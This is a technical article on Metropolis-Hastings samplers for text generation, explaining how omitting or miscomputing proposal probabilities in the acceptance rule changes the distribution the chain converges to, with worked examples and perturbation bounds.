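# Missing proposal probabilities in Markov chain Monte Carlo samplers for text, and the distributions these samplers reach

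## How Metropolis-Hastings samples text, and what its acceptance rule must contain

Metropolis-Hastings is an algorithm for drawing random samples from a probability distribution that is too hard to sample from directly. To sample text, it starts from some text, proposes a change, and accepts the change with a probability set by an acceptance rule. It then repeats this, often thousands of times. If the rule is correct, each text turns up in the long run with the probability that the chosen distribution gives it. A correct rule includes a term for how likely the sampler was to propose the change and how likely it would have been to propose the reverse change. Many text samplers omit all or part of that term, and then they generally sample from a different distribution.

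### Targets known only up to a constant

Ordinary text generation needs none of this. An autoregressive language model gives a probability for the next token (a word or a piece of a word) given all the tokens before it, and the probability of a whole text x is the product of these:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂|x₁) · p(x₃|x₁,x₂) · …

To draw a text from p, one draws token after token until the model produces an end marker. The product that gives the text's probability must include the probability of the end marker. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (Ou, 2022) points out that without this factor, the probabilities of all texts of any given length sum to 1, so the total over all lengths is infinite.

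The trouble starts when one wants texts from a distribution other than p. The main example here is the reward-tilted distribution. Take a reward model, which gives each text a score r(x) for how well people would like it, and define the target distribution as

π(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

The target starts from the language model's probabilities and shifts weight towards texts with a high reward. The number β sets how weakly the reward counts: at β = 0.5 one extra point of reward multiplies a text's weight by about 7.4, at β = 10 by about 1.1. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, arrive at this formula through Bayes' rule, with p as the prior and exp(r(x)/β) as proportional to the chance that a person prefers the text. They regard it as the true target of the usual methods for fine-tuning a model on human preferences, and they sample from it without changing the model's weights.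 (The prompt stays fixed throughout, so the notation leaves it out.)

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Computing it would require adding up p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) over every possible text, which is infeasible because a vocabulary of 50,000 words gives about 10⁹⁴ texts of exactly twenty words. Computing the numerator for a given text takes only one run of the language model and one of the reward model. π is therefore known "up to a constant", which means we can calculate how much more probable one text is than another, but not how probable either of them is.

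Generating text from left to right does not avoid the problem of computing Z. Under π, the probability of the next token is proportional to the language model's probability for it, times the average of exp(r/β) over all the language model's possible completions (own derivation). Computing that average requires the same impossible sum as Z, restricted to texts with a fixed beginning.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, use a target that needs no reward model. Their power distribution is proportional to p(x)^α with α above 1, which concentrates probability on texts that the model already rates as likely. *PreSTO* (2026), which speeds up their sampler, identifies the same obstacle, that exact sampling would require a sum over future continuations. Sampling at low temperature avoids this sum by sharpening each next-token distribution separately, but Karan and Du show with a toy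 case that it gives a different distribution. Let four two-token texts have the weights 0 for aa, 0.40 for ab, 0.25 for ba and 0.25 for bb, and let α be 2. (The weights add up to 0.9, but only their ratios matter.) Under the power distribution, a first token a has weight 0.40² = 0.16 and a first token b has 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125, so a is the likelier start. Low-temperature sampling adds the weights for each first token before squaring, which gives 0.40² = 0.16 for a and 0.50² = 0.25 for b, so b is the likelier start.

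Hard constraints lead to the same kind of target. *CGMH* (Miao, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) aims to generate fluent sentences that contain given keywords. Its target π(x) is proportional to a language model's probability of x if x contains all the keywords, and is zero otherwise.

### Markov chains and the acceptance rule

A Markov chain is a random sequence in which each state depends only on the one before it. For a text sampler, each state is a whole text. A distribution π is stationary for the chain if, whenever the current text has distribution π, the next one does too. Under two mild conditions, the chain also converges to π from any starting text, and the fraction of steps it spends at each text approaches that text's probability under π. The first condition is that the chain can get from any text to any other that has positive probability under π, in some number of steps. The second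 is that it does not run in a cycle of fixed period. Miao and colleagues check the first condition for their sampler by noting that, in the worst case, it can delete every word of one sentence and then insert the words of the other.

The easiest way to make π stationary is to ask for something stronger, called detailed balance. Write P(x→x') for the chance that the chain moves from x to x' in one step. Detailed balance requires, for every pair of texts,

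π(x) · P(x→x') = π(x') · P(x'→x)

In the long run, then, moves from x to x' are as frequent as moves from x' to x. Add up both sides over all x, and the left side is the total probability that arrives at x', while the right side is just π(x'). So π is stationary. (The converse fails: some chains keep π without balancing each pair.)

Metropolis-Hastings builds such a chain in two stages. From the current text x it draws a proposed text x' with probability q(x'|x), where the proposal q can be almost any random procedure for suggesting an edit. It then accepts x' with probability

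a(x'|x) = min(1, π(x')q(x|x') / (π(x)q(x'|x)))

and otherwise keeps x. After a rejection x counts once more as a sample. Metropolis, Rosenbluth and colleagues (1953), in *Equation of State Calculations by Fast Computing Machines*, already warned about this point: a program that skips the repeats will undercount the states from which it refused to move.

The acceptance rule depends on the target only through the ratio π(x')/π(x), in which Z cancels. For the reward-tilted distribution, this ratio is p(x')/p(x) times exp((r(x') − r(x))/β), and both factors are computable.

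Sawyer (2010), in *The Metropolitan-Hastings Algorithm and Extensions*, gives the proof of detailed balance in a form that fits on three lines. For two different texts x and x', the long-run frequency of moves from x to x' is

π(x) · q(x'|x) · a(x'|x)

= π(x)q(x'|x) · min(1, π(x')q(x|x') / (π(x)q(x'|x)))

= min(π(x)q(x'|x), π(x')q(x|x'))

The last line stays the same when x and x' trade places, so moves from x' to x are as frequent as moves from x to x'. This argument requires q to be the procedure that the program actually ran, and the acceptance rule to use q's probabilities in both directions, but q doesn't have to be a good proposal.

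Could a different acceptance function avoid the q terms? Not if the chain is to satisfy detailed balance. Dividing the balance equation through shows that any acceptance function a must satisfy

a(x'|x) / a(x|x') = [π(x')/π(x)] · [q(x|x')/q(x'|x)]

(own derivation). The second bracket is the proposal ratio, or Hastings correction. Hastings (1970), in *Monte Carlo sampling methods using Markov chains and their applications*, allowed a family of acceptance functions. One of them, due to Barker, accepts with probability R/(1+R), where R is the right-hand side of the equation above. Sawyer proves that the version with the minimum accepts at least as often as any other valid choice, which is a good reason to prefer it. But all of these functions take the proposal ratio as an input.

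A correct acceptance rule determines which distribution the chain converges to, but not how quickly. Karan and Du warn that the number of steps needed can grow exponentially for long texts.

### The 1953 rule and the 1970 rule

The q terms are missing from the original algorithm, and for a sound reason. Metropolis and colleagues simulated particles in a box, 224 of them in the published runs. Their general method shifts one particle to a random point in a small square centred on its present place. If the move lowers the energy, the program accepts it; if the move raises the energy by ΔE, the program accepts it with probability exp(−ΔE/kT), where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. In the notation used here this is

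a(x'|x) = min(1, π(x')/π(x))

The acceptance rule is correct without the proposal ratio because the squares all have the same size. If the new place lies in the square around the old one, then the old place lies in the square around the new one, and the two moves are equally likely to be proposed. Metropolis and colleagues state this equality as a step in their proof. A proposal with q(x'|x) = q(x|x') for all pairs is called symmetric, and its ratio is 1.

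Hastings dropped this requirement by letting q be the transition matrix of an arbitrary Markov chain and including the probabilities of proposing a move and its reverse in the acceptance test. The 1953 method is the special case in which these two probabilities are equal.

A small change to the proposal is enough to leave that special case. Sawyer works through random walks whose step size h depends on the current point, for example because the target is rough in one region and flat in another. The jump is still equally likely to go up or down, but its density contains a factor 1/h evaluated at the starting point. The reverse jump starts from a different point, where h may differ, so the acceptance rule must include the ratio of the two step sizes as well as the ratio of the noise densities. Text has an exact counterpart, since a long text has more places to edit than a short one.

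### Why proposals for text are almost never symmetric

Most proposals for text come from language models, because random words would produce nonsense and the sampler would reject nearly all of it. Single-word edits usually come from a masked language model, such as BERT, which is trained to predict hidden tokens in real sentences from the words on both sides. It gives a probability for every word that might fill a gap, but it does not directly give one for a whole text.

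Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2021), in *Exposing the Implicit Energy Networks behind Masked Language Models via Metropolis--Hastings*, give the two proposal probabilities for this case. The sampler masks one token of x and draws a replacement from the model's distribution for that position. Since x and x' differ only there, they are identical once the token is masked, and a single run of the model gives both q(x'|x), the probability of the new token, and q(x|x'), the probability of the old one. The proposal is therefore symmetric only when the model gives both tokens the same probability.

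In a made-up example (own derivation), the current text is "The nurse helped the convalescent to a chair", and the proposed text replaces "convalescent" with "patient". The masked model gives "patient" a probability of 0.6 in this gap and "convalescent" 0.0006, and the target rates the "patient" sentence 100 times as probable as the other. For the move from "convalescent" to "patient", the target ratio is 100 and the proposal ratio is 0.0006/0.6 = 0.001, so the sampler accepts with probability 0.1. It rejects nine in ten of these moves, even though the new sentence is much more probable, because this makes moves in the two directions equally frequent. In units of the "convalescent" sentence's probability, moves to "patient" have the frequency 1 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and moves back have 100 × 0.0006 × 1 = 0.06. The rejections offset the masked model's preference for "patient", which it proposes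 a thousand times as often as "convalescent".

*Mix and Match* (2022), which also draws replacement words from BERT, explains the rule intuitively. A proposed text is more acceptable if it has high probability under the target and a low probability of being proposed again. Without the proposal probabilities, the masked model's bias towards common words would count twice, once in the proposals and again through a target that tends to share that bias. In the example, the chain would then favour "patient" by 100,000 to 1 instead of 100 to 1, because it would converge to the product of the target and the proposal's own distribution.

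### The parts of the proposal probability

A single number for the gap was enough in that example because the edit could only be a replacement and because the position was equally likely in both directions. In general a sampler makes several random choices on its way from x to x', and q multiplies them:

q(x'|x) = (chance of this kind of edit) × (chance of this position) × (chance of these new tokens)

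The reverse probability q(x|x') has the same three factors, but for the edit that undoes the first one. Sometimes more than one edit leads to the same text. For example, the sampler can delete either "very" in "a very very old house". It must then either add up the probabilities of all the edits that lead from x to x', or pair each edit with one particular reverse edit and compare the probabilities of those two (own derivation).

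When a sampler can do more than replace words, its acceptance rule must also account for the probability of choosing each kind of edit. Miao and colleagues' sampler replaces, inserts or deletes a word, each with probability 1/3. A deletion reverses an insertion, so the acceptance rule for an insertion includes the probability of choosing a deletion divided by the probability of choosing an insertion. Here that factor is 1, so it is easy to overlook. If a sampler chose insertions half the time and deletions a quarter of the time, the factor would be 1/2 for every insertion and 2 for every deletion.

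The position factor cancels whenever the chosen position is equally likely from both texts. In Karan and Du's basic scheme, all texts have the same length T, and the sampler picks the point from which to rewrite with probability 1/T in both directions. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026), which runs several chains at different values of α, draws the restart position from a distribution that does not depend on the current text, so the factor cancels there too. When lengths differ and the sampler draws uniformly from the current text's positions, the probability is 1/|x| for the move from x to x' and 1/|x'| for the reverse move. Faria and Smith include the resulting factor, |x|/|x'|, in their acceptance rule.

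The factor for the new tokens depends on how many the sampler draws and which tokens the model conditions on. If the sampler masks one token, the factor is the masked model's probability for the new token. Goyal and colleagues also mask several tokens at once, and the factor is then the product of the model's probabilities for the new tokens, each conditioned only on the tokens left visible. When an autoregressive model generates a new ending, the factor is the product of its next-token probabilities over that ending, and the reverse factor is the same product over the old ending.

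The sampler in *A Block Metropolis-Hastings Sampler for Controllable Energy-based Text Generation* (2023) prompts Flan-T5-XXL, an instruction-following language model, to edit the current sentence x, and uses the output x' as the proposal. The kind of edit, its position and the new tokens are all covered by one factor, the probability that the model writes all of x' when its prompt contains x. The reverse factor is the probability that the model writes all of x when its prompt contains x'. Sampling does not produce the reverse factor, so the program must run the model separately to compute it. An interface that returns only text does not allow this.

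A sampler can omit any one of these factors while getting the others right, and the size of the error depends heavily on which one it omits (own derivation). If it draws positions uniformly and omits the length ratio, the acceptance ratio for a move from twenty tokens to ten is off by a factor of 2. If it omits the factor for a twenty-token rewrite, and each new token was twice as likely under the proposal as the corresponding old token is under the reverse proposal, the acceptance ratio is off by a factor of 2²⁰, about a million.

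## What a chain samples from when the proposal ratio is missing

A chain that omits the proposal ratio usually still converges to some distribution. For many proposals, a short calculation gives that distribution, and sometimes it is the target.

The calculation needs a reversible proposal. Suppose a program runs the proposal q on its own and accepts every move. If that chain satisfies detailed balance with some distribution μ, so that

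μ(x) · q(x'|x) = μ(x') · q(x|x')

for every pair of texts, then q is reversible and μ is the proposal's own distribution. The simplest case is a proposal that draws every new text from one fixed distribution and ignores the current text. Then q(x'|x) is just μ(x'), and both sides equal μ(x)μ(x').

### The product μ·w

Let the sampler accept each proposed text with probability min(1, w(x')/w(x)), where w is any positive function of the text. The chain then samples from the distribution proportional to μ(x) · w(x). To see why, write ν(x) = μ(x)w(x)/c, where c makes the probabilities sum to 1, and work out how often the chain moves from x to x' once it has distribution ν:

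ν(x) · q(x'|x) · min(1, w(x')/w(x))

= (1/c) · μ(x)q(x'|x) · w(x) · min(1, w(x')/w(x))

= (1/c) · μ(x)q(x'|x) · min(w(x), w(x'))

Swapping x and x' leaves the factor μ(x)q(x'|x) unchanged because q is reversible, and it also leaves the minimum unchanged. Moves in the two directions are therefore equally frequent, so ν is stationary (own derivation). The proof does not depend on π, so the rejections multiply μ by whatever function w the programmer puts into the acceptance test.

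If w = π, the sampler accepts or rejects using the target ratio alone, and the chain samples from μ·π. If w = π/μ, the chain samples from π. This second choice is ordinary Metropolis-Hastings, because the proposal ratio q(x|x')/q(x'|x) equals μ(x)/μ(x') when the proposal is reversible with respect to μ. If a sampler includes only part of the proposal ratio, and that part equals g(x)/g(x') for some function g, the chain samples from π·μ/g.

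An example with three texts, A, B and C, shows the size of the effect (own derivation). The target gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the sampler proposes them with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, independently of the current text. Multiplying each text's target probability by its proposal probability gives 0.35, 0.06 and 0.02, which add up to 0.43.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target π | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
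| Proposals μ | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Uncorrected chain, μ·π | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

The total variation distance from the target is 0.31 for the uncorrected chain and 0.20 for the raw proposals, so the acceptance test gives a worse result than no test. This happens because π and μ both favour A. The correct rule always accepts moves from A to B and accepts moves back with probability 0.48, whereas the uncorrected rule accepts moves from A to B with probability 0.6 and always accepts moves back.

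The acceptance rate doesn't reveal the error either. If proposals identical to the current text count as accepted, the uncorrected chain accepts 88% of proposals and the correct one accepts 79%, so someone tuning the sampler for a higher acceptance rate would choose the uncorrected chain.

For text, μ is often less obvious than in this example. Suppose an editing program lists every synonym swap its thesaurus allows in the current sentence and proposes one uniformly at random. Suppose also that the thesaurus is symmetric, so if it offers "big" for "large", it also offers "large" for "big". If the current sentence has 30 possible swaps and the new one has 10, the program proposes the swap with probability 1/30 and the reverse swap with probability 1/10. *Lecture-22*, a set of lecture notes on reversible Markov chains, proves that a random walk on a graph with weighted edges is reversible and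 that its long-run share of time at each point is proportional to the total weight of the edges there. When the weights are equal, that share is proportional to the number of edges, which here is the number of available swaps, n(x). The thesaurus proposal therefore has μ(x) proportional to n(x), and without the proposal ratio the chain samples from a distribution proportional to n(x)·π(x). Relative to the 10-swap sentence, it visits the 30-swap sentence three times as often as it would under π.

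Sawyer describes adding such a factor deliberately, to make the chain visit some region more often. One multiplies the target by a chosen function H in the acceptance test, then divides each sample's contribution by H when taking averages. Dividing by μ in the same way can correct the output of an uncorrected chain if μ is known (own derivation). In the three-text world, weights of 1/0.7, 1/0.2 and 1/0.1 turn the shares 0.81, 0.14 and 0.05 back into 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With real texts, μ can vary by many orders of magnitude, and then a few samples carry almost all the weight.

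### An absent ratio that has cancelled

The formula μ·w also means that nobody can diagnose an error just by noticing that an acceptance rule has no q in it. Consider the reward-tilted distribution, π(x) proportional to p(x) · exp(r(x)/β), and let the sampler draw each proposal as a complete new response from the language model p. Then μ = p, and the correct w is

π(x)/μ(x) ∝ exp(r(x)/β)

The exact acceptance probability is min(1, exp((r(x') − r(x))/β)). It contains no proposal probabilities or language model probabilities because the two cancel each other.

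Suppose a programmer sees that rule, thinks the language model's probability is missing from the target, and adds it back. The test then uses the full target ratio, so w is p·exp(r/β) and the chain samples from p²·exp(r/β), which counts the model's probability twice. If two responses have the same reward and the model rates one ten times as probable as the other, the chain samples that one 100 times as often instead of 10 times.

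Whether the longer rule is wrong depends on the intended target, though. If the reward is the same for all texts, the rule samples from p², which is the power distribution of the previous section with α = 2. For independent draws from p, the correct acceptance ratio is p(x')/p(x) for that target and (p(x')/p(x))^(α − 1) for a general α (own derivation).

Chang and Ye (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Initial Noise Optimization for Efficient Generative Model Alignment*, state the reward-only rule for image generators. Their generator turns a vector of random noise into an image without further randomness, so they can sample noise vectors instead of images. They draw each proposed vector from the Gaussian distribution on which the generator was trained, accept or reject it based on the difference in reward, and prove that the chain converges to the reward-tilted distribution over noise. They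 use only a few of these proposals, between other kinds of updates. Once the current vector has a high reward, a new draw rarely matches that reward, and the sampler rejects almost every proposal.

*Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (2026), by Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid, studies a case in which part of the ratio cancels and the rest can be computed. The paper combines several language models, each tuned for a different reward. The target is a weighted geometric average of the probabilities that the models give to a complete response. A practical decoder instead averages their next-token probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1 at every token, which yields a different distribution. The product of those rescaling constants, ρ(x), equals the ratio of target to proposal up to a constant factor. The program records ρ during generation and replaces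 the current response x with a new response x' with probability min(1, ρ(x')/ρ(x)), without running any model again.

Their smallest example has four possible responses and a uniform target. Two models both give the first token the value 0 with probability 3/8 and the value 1 with probability 5/8. They also agree on the second token after 0 but disagree sharply after 1, so ρ is 1 for responses that begin with 0 and 0.6 for those that begin with 1. The decoder's responses begin with 1 with probability 5/8, while the target probability is 1/2. One accept-or-reject step lowers this to 17/32, or about 0.53. If the program tested the target ratio instead, the ratio would be 1 for every pair, so the program would accept every proposal and the probability would stay at 5/8 (own derivation).

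The cancellation makes these rules exact in the long run, but that may take more candidates than one can generate. Kurennoy and colleagues show that the required number of responses grows exponentially with length if small differences between target and decoder accumulate token by token. For a response made of N independent copies of the example, the natural logarithm of this number grows like 0.0323·N, plus a term of the order of √N. By the leading term alone, 100 copies need about 25 candidates and 1,000 copies need about 10¹⁴ (own calculation). No rule for choosing among the candidates avoids this, since it can only choose responses that the decoder has proposed.

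On problems small enough to enumerate, the first update removed roughly 70–95% of the average initial error, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. Sawyer's warning applies when independent proposals rarely reach texts with high probability under the target. Running averages may then seem to settle on a wrong value, even after a million or ten million steps.

### Proposals that go round in loops

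All of this relied on the proposal satisfying detailed balance with respect to some distribution μ, but for many proposals no such distribution exists. For example, a rewriting program might turn formal text (A) into plain text (B), plain text into chatty text (C), and chatty text back into formal text, stepping in that direction with probability 0.8 and in the opposite direction with probability 0.2. Run on its own, the program spends a third of its time at each text. But it moves from A to B four times as often as from B to A, so detailed balance fails.

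Kolmogorov's criterion detects such proposals without any knowledge of μ. It requires that for every loop of texts, the product of the transition probabilities is the same in both directions:

q(x₁|x₀) · q(x₂|x₁) · … · q(x₀|xₙ) = q(xₙ|x₀) · … · q(x₁|x₂) · q(x₀|x₁)

*Lecture-22* proves that a chain in its stationary distribution is reversible if and only if, for every loop, the product of the transition probabilities is the same in both directions. If the chain is reversible, three texts A, B and C satisfy a detailed balance equation for each pair. When the three equations are multiplied together, μ(A), μ(B) and μ(C) each appear once on both sides and cancel, which leaves the loop condition. For the rewriting program, the product is 0.8³ = 0.512 in one direction and 0.2³ = 0.008 in the other, a factor of 64.

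When the criterion holds, one can compute μ by multiplying the ratios of forward to backward probability along any path from a reference text to x. The criterion ensures that every path gives the same product (own derivation).

The same notes show that a chain is always reversible if only one path connects any two states. This guarantee doesn't cover text samplers, because their edits can form loops. For example, a sampler can change the first word of a sentence, then the second, then restore the first and then the second. Masked-model proposals pass the reversibility test for such loops only if the model's predictions at different positions fit one joint distribution.

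What happens if the sampler accepts the rewriting program's proposals on the target ratio alone? Take the same target as before, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The moves then have these probabilities (own derivation):

- A to B: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and B to A: 0.2
- B to C: 0.8 × 0.667 = 0.533, and C to B: 0.2
- C to A: 0.8, and A to C: 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08

The chain's stationary distribution is about (0.436, 0.345, 0.219), a total variation distance of 0.064 from the target. A naive use of μ·π would predict the target exactly, because the proposal on its own has a uniform stationary distribution. If the program instead steps in the direction A→C→B→A with probability 0.8, the chain's stationary distribution becomes about (0.545, 0.248, 0.207). A is then too frequent instead of too rare, even though the proposal's own stationary distribution is still uniform.

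This also rules out replacing μ with any other fixed function (own derivation). Suppose the uncorrected chain sampled from f·π for every target π, where f depends on the proposal but not on the target. With a uniform target, the sampler accepts every move and the result is uniform, so f would have to be constant. The chain would then sample from π for every target, which it does not do.

There is a general formula for the stationary distribution of a finite chain, but it is of little practical help. The probability of each state is proportional to a sum with one term for every tree of transitions that leads from all the other states to it. If every text can turn directly into every other, each sum has three terms for three texts and 10⁸ terms for ten.

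The full Metropolis-Hastings rule still samples from the target when the rewriting program makes the proposals, because its proof does not assume a reversible proposal. From A, it accepts the step to B with probability 0.15 and always accepts the step to C, even though C is less probable than B under the target. However, it accepts only 40% of proposals, compared with 72% for the uncorrected chain.

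### Accepting on a recorded choice

When edits at several positions can turn x into the same x', q(x'|x) is the sum of the probabilities of those edits, and computing it can take one model run per position.

The sampler can record which choice it made and ignore the others. Sawyer gives the argument for a sampler that picks one of several proposal procedures with fixed probabilities and uses only that procedure's proposal ratio. Each procedure, with its own acceptance test, satisfies detailed balance with respect to π. The mixture does too, because a weighted average of the balance equations is also a balance equation.

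The probabilities of the choice need not be fixed (own derivation). Let s(i|x) be the chance of choosing i when the current text is x, and qᵢ(x'|x) the chance of proposing x' given that choice. Accept with probability

min(1, π(x') s(i|x') qᵢ(x|x') / (π(x) s(i|x) qᵢ(x'|x)))

The frequency of moves from x to x' by way of choice i is then

min(π(x) s(i|x) qᵢ(x'|x), π(x') s(i|x') qᵢ(x|x'))

which is the same for the move back by way of i. Adding up over i gives detailed balance for the whole chain. If the edit and its reversal carry different labels, as with inserting and deleting a word, the rule still works provided that each choice has exactly one partner and the numerator uses the partner's probabilities.

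The factor s(i|x')/s(i|x) is easy to omit when the sampler's choice of position depends on the text. For example, a sampler that favors words to which the model assigns low probability might pick the fifth word of x with probability 0.4 and replace it with a word that fits well. If it would pick the fifth word of the new text with probability only 0.05, the acceptance ratio must include the factor 0.05/0.4 = 1/8. If a sampler instead picks uniformly from n(x) options and omits only this factor, it samples from a distribution proportional to n(x)·π(x), as in the thesaurus example. The length ratio for texts of different lengths is a factor of the same kind. When the sampler favors low-probability words, the missing factor depends on i as well as on the text, and the resulting distribution usually has no such product formula.

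The chain that uses the recorded choice and the chain that sums over all choices both sample from π, but the first can accept fewer moves. Sawyer remarks that there is no simple relationship between the two. However, the recorded version never moves between two different texts more often than the summed version, because a sum of minima never exceeds the minimum of the sums (own derivation). Suppose two positions both lead from x to x'. For the first position, π times the proposal probability is 0.03 for the move and 0.01 for its reversal, and for the second it is 0.01 and 0.03. The recorded version makes the move with frequency 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, and the summed version with frequency 0.04.

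Sawyer also allows the sampler to visit the positions in a fixed order, such as left to right, instead of choosing them at random. Each step with a correct acceptance test leaves π invariant, so the whole sweep does too. The sweep generally fails detailed balance, however, because running it backwards would visit the positions in the opposite order.

### Approximate ratios

Some samplers include the proposal ratio but compute it inaccurately. If the error multiplies the acceptance ratio by exp(h(x') − h(x)), where h is some function of a single text, the chain samples from π·exp(h), because the computed acceptance ratio is the correct one for that target (own derivation). Dropping the proposal ratio for a reversible proposal is the special case h = log μ.

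Errors in the reward have this form. If a reward model scores a text 0.5 too high and β is 0.5, the text appears e¹ ≈ 2.7 times too often relative to a text that the model scores correctly. At β = 0.1, the same error makes it appear e⁵ ≈ 148 times too often. A rounding error in log π(x) also has this form if the program gets the same rounded value each time it scores the same text.

One can test whether an error has this form by applying Kolmogorov's idea to the error factors, which must multiply to 1 around every loop. A program that doubles every acceptance ratio fails this test on the shortest loop, from x to x' and back, because the two factors of 2 multiply to 4. Z cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio, but the factor of 2 multiplies the whole ratio and remains. For two texts with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 and a symmetric proposal, the correct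 ratios are 1/2 and 2. Doubling makes them 1 and 4, so the sampler accepts every move and spends equal time at both texts (own derivation).

When a sampler estimates π(x) with random error, the distribution it reaches can depend on whether it stores the estimates. Alquier, Friel and colleagues (2014), in *Noisy Monte Carlo*, compare two samplers that replace π(x) with an unbiased random estimate. One makes a fresh estimate for the current text at every step and only approximates the target. The other keeps the estimate it used when it accepted the text and targets π exactly, a result they credit to Andrieu and Roberts. Storing the score could therefore reduce the harm from a judge that scores the same response differently each time. But the result requires an unbiased estimate of the target's weight, and an unbiased score r does not give an unbiased exp(r/β).

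### Bounds on the effect of small errors

Without an exact formula, one can still consider the size of the error in each step, but even a small error may move the stationary distribution a long way. *A Survey of Monte Carlo Methods for Parameter Estimation* (2021) cautions that a chain that closely approximates another may not have a stationary distribution near the other's, or may have none at all.

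The standard guarantee comes from Mitrophanov (2005), in *Sensitivity and Convergence of Uniformly Ergodic Markov Chains*. Run the correct chain and the faulty chain for one step from the same text, and let ε be the largest total variation distance between the two results, over all starting texts. Then run the correct chain for one step from two different texts, and let τ be the largest distance that can remain between those two results. If τ is below 1 and the faulty chain has a stationary distribution π̃, then

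distance(π̃, π) ≤ ε / (1 − τ)

In each step, the faulty chain adds an error of at most ε, while the correct dynamics shrink the existing error by a factor of τ. The total error is therefore at most ε(1 + τ + τ² + …), which equals the bound ε/(1 − τ).

For a sampler that makes one small edit per step τ equals 1, because no single step can bring two very different texts to the same result, so the two one-step distributions have no text in common. Mitrophanov therefore also gives a bound in terms of the speed of convergence. Suppose that after n steps the correct chain's distance from π is at most Cρⁿ from any starting text, with ρ below 1. Then

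distance(π̃, π) ≤ (m + Cρᵐ/(1 − ρ)) · ε

where m is the number of steps until Cρⁿ has fallen to 1 or below. (Mitrophanov's distances are twice the total variation distance, which affects the value of C but not the form of the bound.) The factor in front of ε is roughly the time that the chain takes to forget where it started.

When a chain mixes slowly, the effects of errors from many past steps persist and add up. *Optimal approximating Markov chains for Bayesian inference* (2015) shows this with a two-state example. The correct chain switches states with probability b in either direction and spends half its time at each. The faulty chain leaves the first state with probability b − ε and the second with probability b + ε. It spends (b + ε)/(2b) of its time at the first state, so the stationary error is ε/(2b), which equals the first bound. With ε = 0.005 and b = 0.25, the error is 0.01.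 With the same ε and b = 0.01, the error is 0.25, and the chain spends three quarters of its time at one of two equally probable texts. The stationary error depends on the size of ε relative to the probability of moving, which is small in a sampler that rejects 99 proposals in 100.

Other classical bounds of this kind also generally multiply a worst-case one-step error by a mixing time or a similar quantity, according to *Second-order perturbation bounds for Gibbs samplers under strong spatial mixing* (2026). *Perturbation Analysis of Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Graphical Models* (2023) says that many of them require 1/ε, where ε is the one-step error, to be much larger than the time to convergence. A sampler that takes 10,000 steps to converge would need a one-step error well below 0.0001 for such a result to apply.

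The bound can be very loose when the true shift is modest. One of Mitrophanov's numerical examples is a slow three-state chain with a one-step error of 0.0003 in total variation distance. Different versions of the bound limit the shift in the stationary distribution to between 0.034 and 0.30. The actual shift is 0.0074, about 25 times the one-step error (own calculation). For the rewriting program and its loop, ε is 0.4 and τ is 0.55, so the first bound permits a distance of 0.88, while the true distance is 0.064.

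Alquier and colleagues apply the theorem directly to acceptance tests. If the expected error in the computed acceptance ratio is at most δ for every pair of texts, the same bound holds with δ in place of ε, whether the approximation is random or deterministic. In their examples, they found the condition on δ fairly easy to check and the condition on convergence typically hard. If texts have a maximum length, the convergence condition holds whenever the chain converges, as Mitrophanov points out for finite chains in general, but nobody knows the values of C and ρ for a realistic text sampler. Without a maximum length, the condition may fail. When it does, Alquier and colleagues use a weaker theorem, which shows that the stationary distribution approaches π as the approximation improves but doesn't give the rate.

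The bounds are rarely useful when the proposal ratio is missing altogether. In the earlier example of the nurse and the convalescent, omitting the ratio raises the acceptance probability from 0.1 to 1. Multiplying an error of that size by any realistic convergence time gives a bound above 1, which is uninformative because total variation distance never exceeds 1.

By Mitrophanov's theorem, two chains that start from the same text differ by at most n·ε after n steps, however slowly they mix. With ε = 0.001, the output distributions of a corrected and an uncorrected sampler differ by at most 0.02 after twenty steps. A comparison after so few steps would find almost no difference, even though both samplers may still be far from their stationary distributions.

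## Replacing single tokens with a masked language model

Replacing a single token has the simplest proposal ratio of any text edit. If the sampler picks positions uniformly, the position probabilities cancel and the ratio contains only the probabilities of the new and old tokens. Published samplers depart from the exact rule either by omitting the acceptance test or by using one that ignores these two token probabilities.

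### One step of the sampler

Let x₋ᵢ be the text x with position i masked, and let m(v|x₋ᵢ) be the probability that the masked language model assigns to token v at position i. One step runs as follows.

1. Pick a position i at random and mask it.
2. Run the masked model and draw a new token x'ᵢ from m(·|x₋ᵢ).
3. Read the probabilities of the new token and the old token from the same output.
4. Compute how probable the target makes x' relative to x, and accept or reject.

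*Mix and Match* writes the target as π(x) ∝ exp(−E(x)), where the energy E is a weighted sum of scores from separate models. BERT scores fluency and a classifier scores an attribute such as positive sentiment. When the task is to revise an existing sentence, two further terms penalize changed words and changed meaning. In the notation used here, the acceptance probability is

a(x'|x) = min(1, e^(−E(x')) · m(xᵢ|x₋ᵢ) / (e^(−E(x)) · m(x'ᵢ|x₋ᵢ)))

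In a made-up example, a sampler steering towards positive sentiment proposes to change "The soup was lovely" to "The soup was bland". The classifier's probability of positive sentiment falls from 0.9 to 0.1, and the fluency energy rises by 0.5, so the target ratio is (1/9) · e^(−0.5), about 0.067. The masked model gives "lovely" probability 0.03 and "bland" 0.01, so the proposal ratio is 3. The sampler therefore accepts with probability 0.20, but would accept with probability 0.067 if it left out the token probabilities.

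The sampler gets the token probabilities without extra computation, but the energy takes much more. To compute the fluency score, the sampler masks each position in turn and adds up BERT's scores for the actual tokens, so a text of twenty tokens needs twenty runs of the model. Goyal and colleagues calculate that the computation for one sweep over all positions grows with the square of the text's length with an acceptance test, and in proportion to the length without one. Dropping the test therefore saves nearly all of the computation.

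### Leaving out the acceptance test

Skipping the accept/reject step is correct in one case, when m(v|x₋ᵢ) equals the target's probability of v given the rest of the text. Then π(x')/π(x) equals m(x'ᵢ|x₋ᵢ)/m(xᵢ|x₋ᵢ), so the target and proposal ratios cancel and the rule accepts every proposal. This special case of Metropolis-Hastings is called Gibbs sampling.

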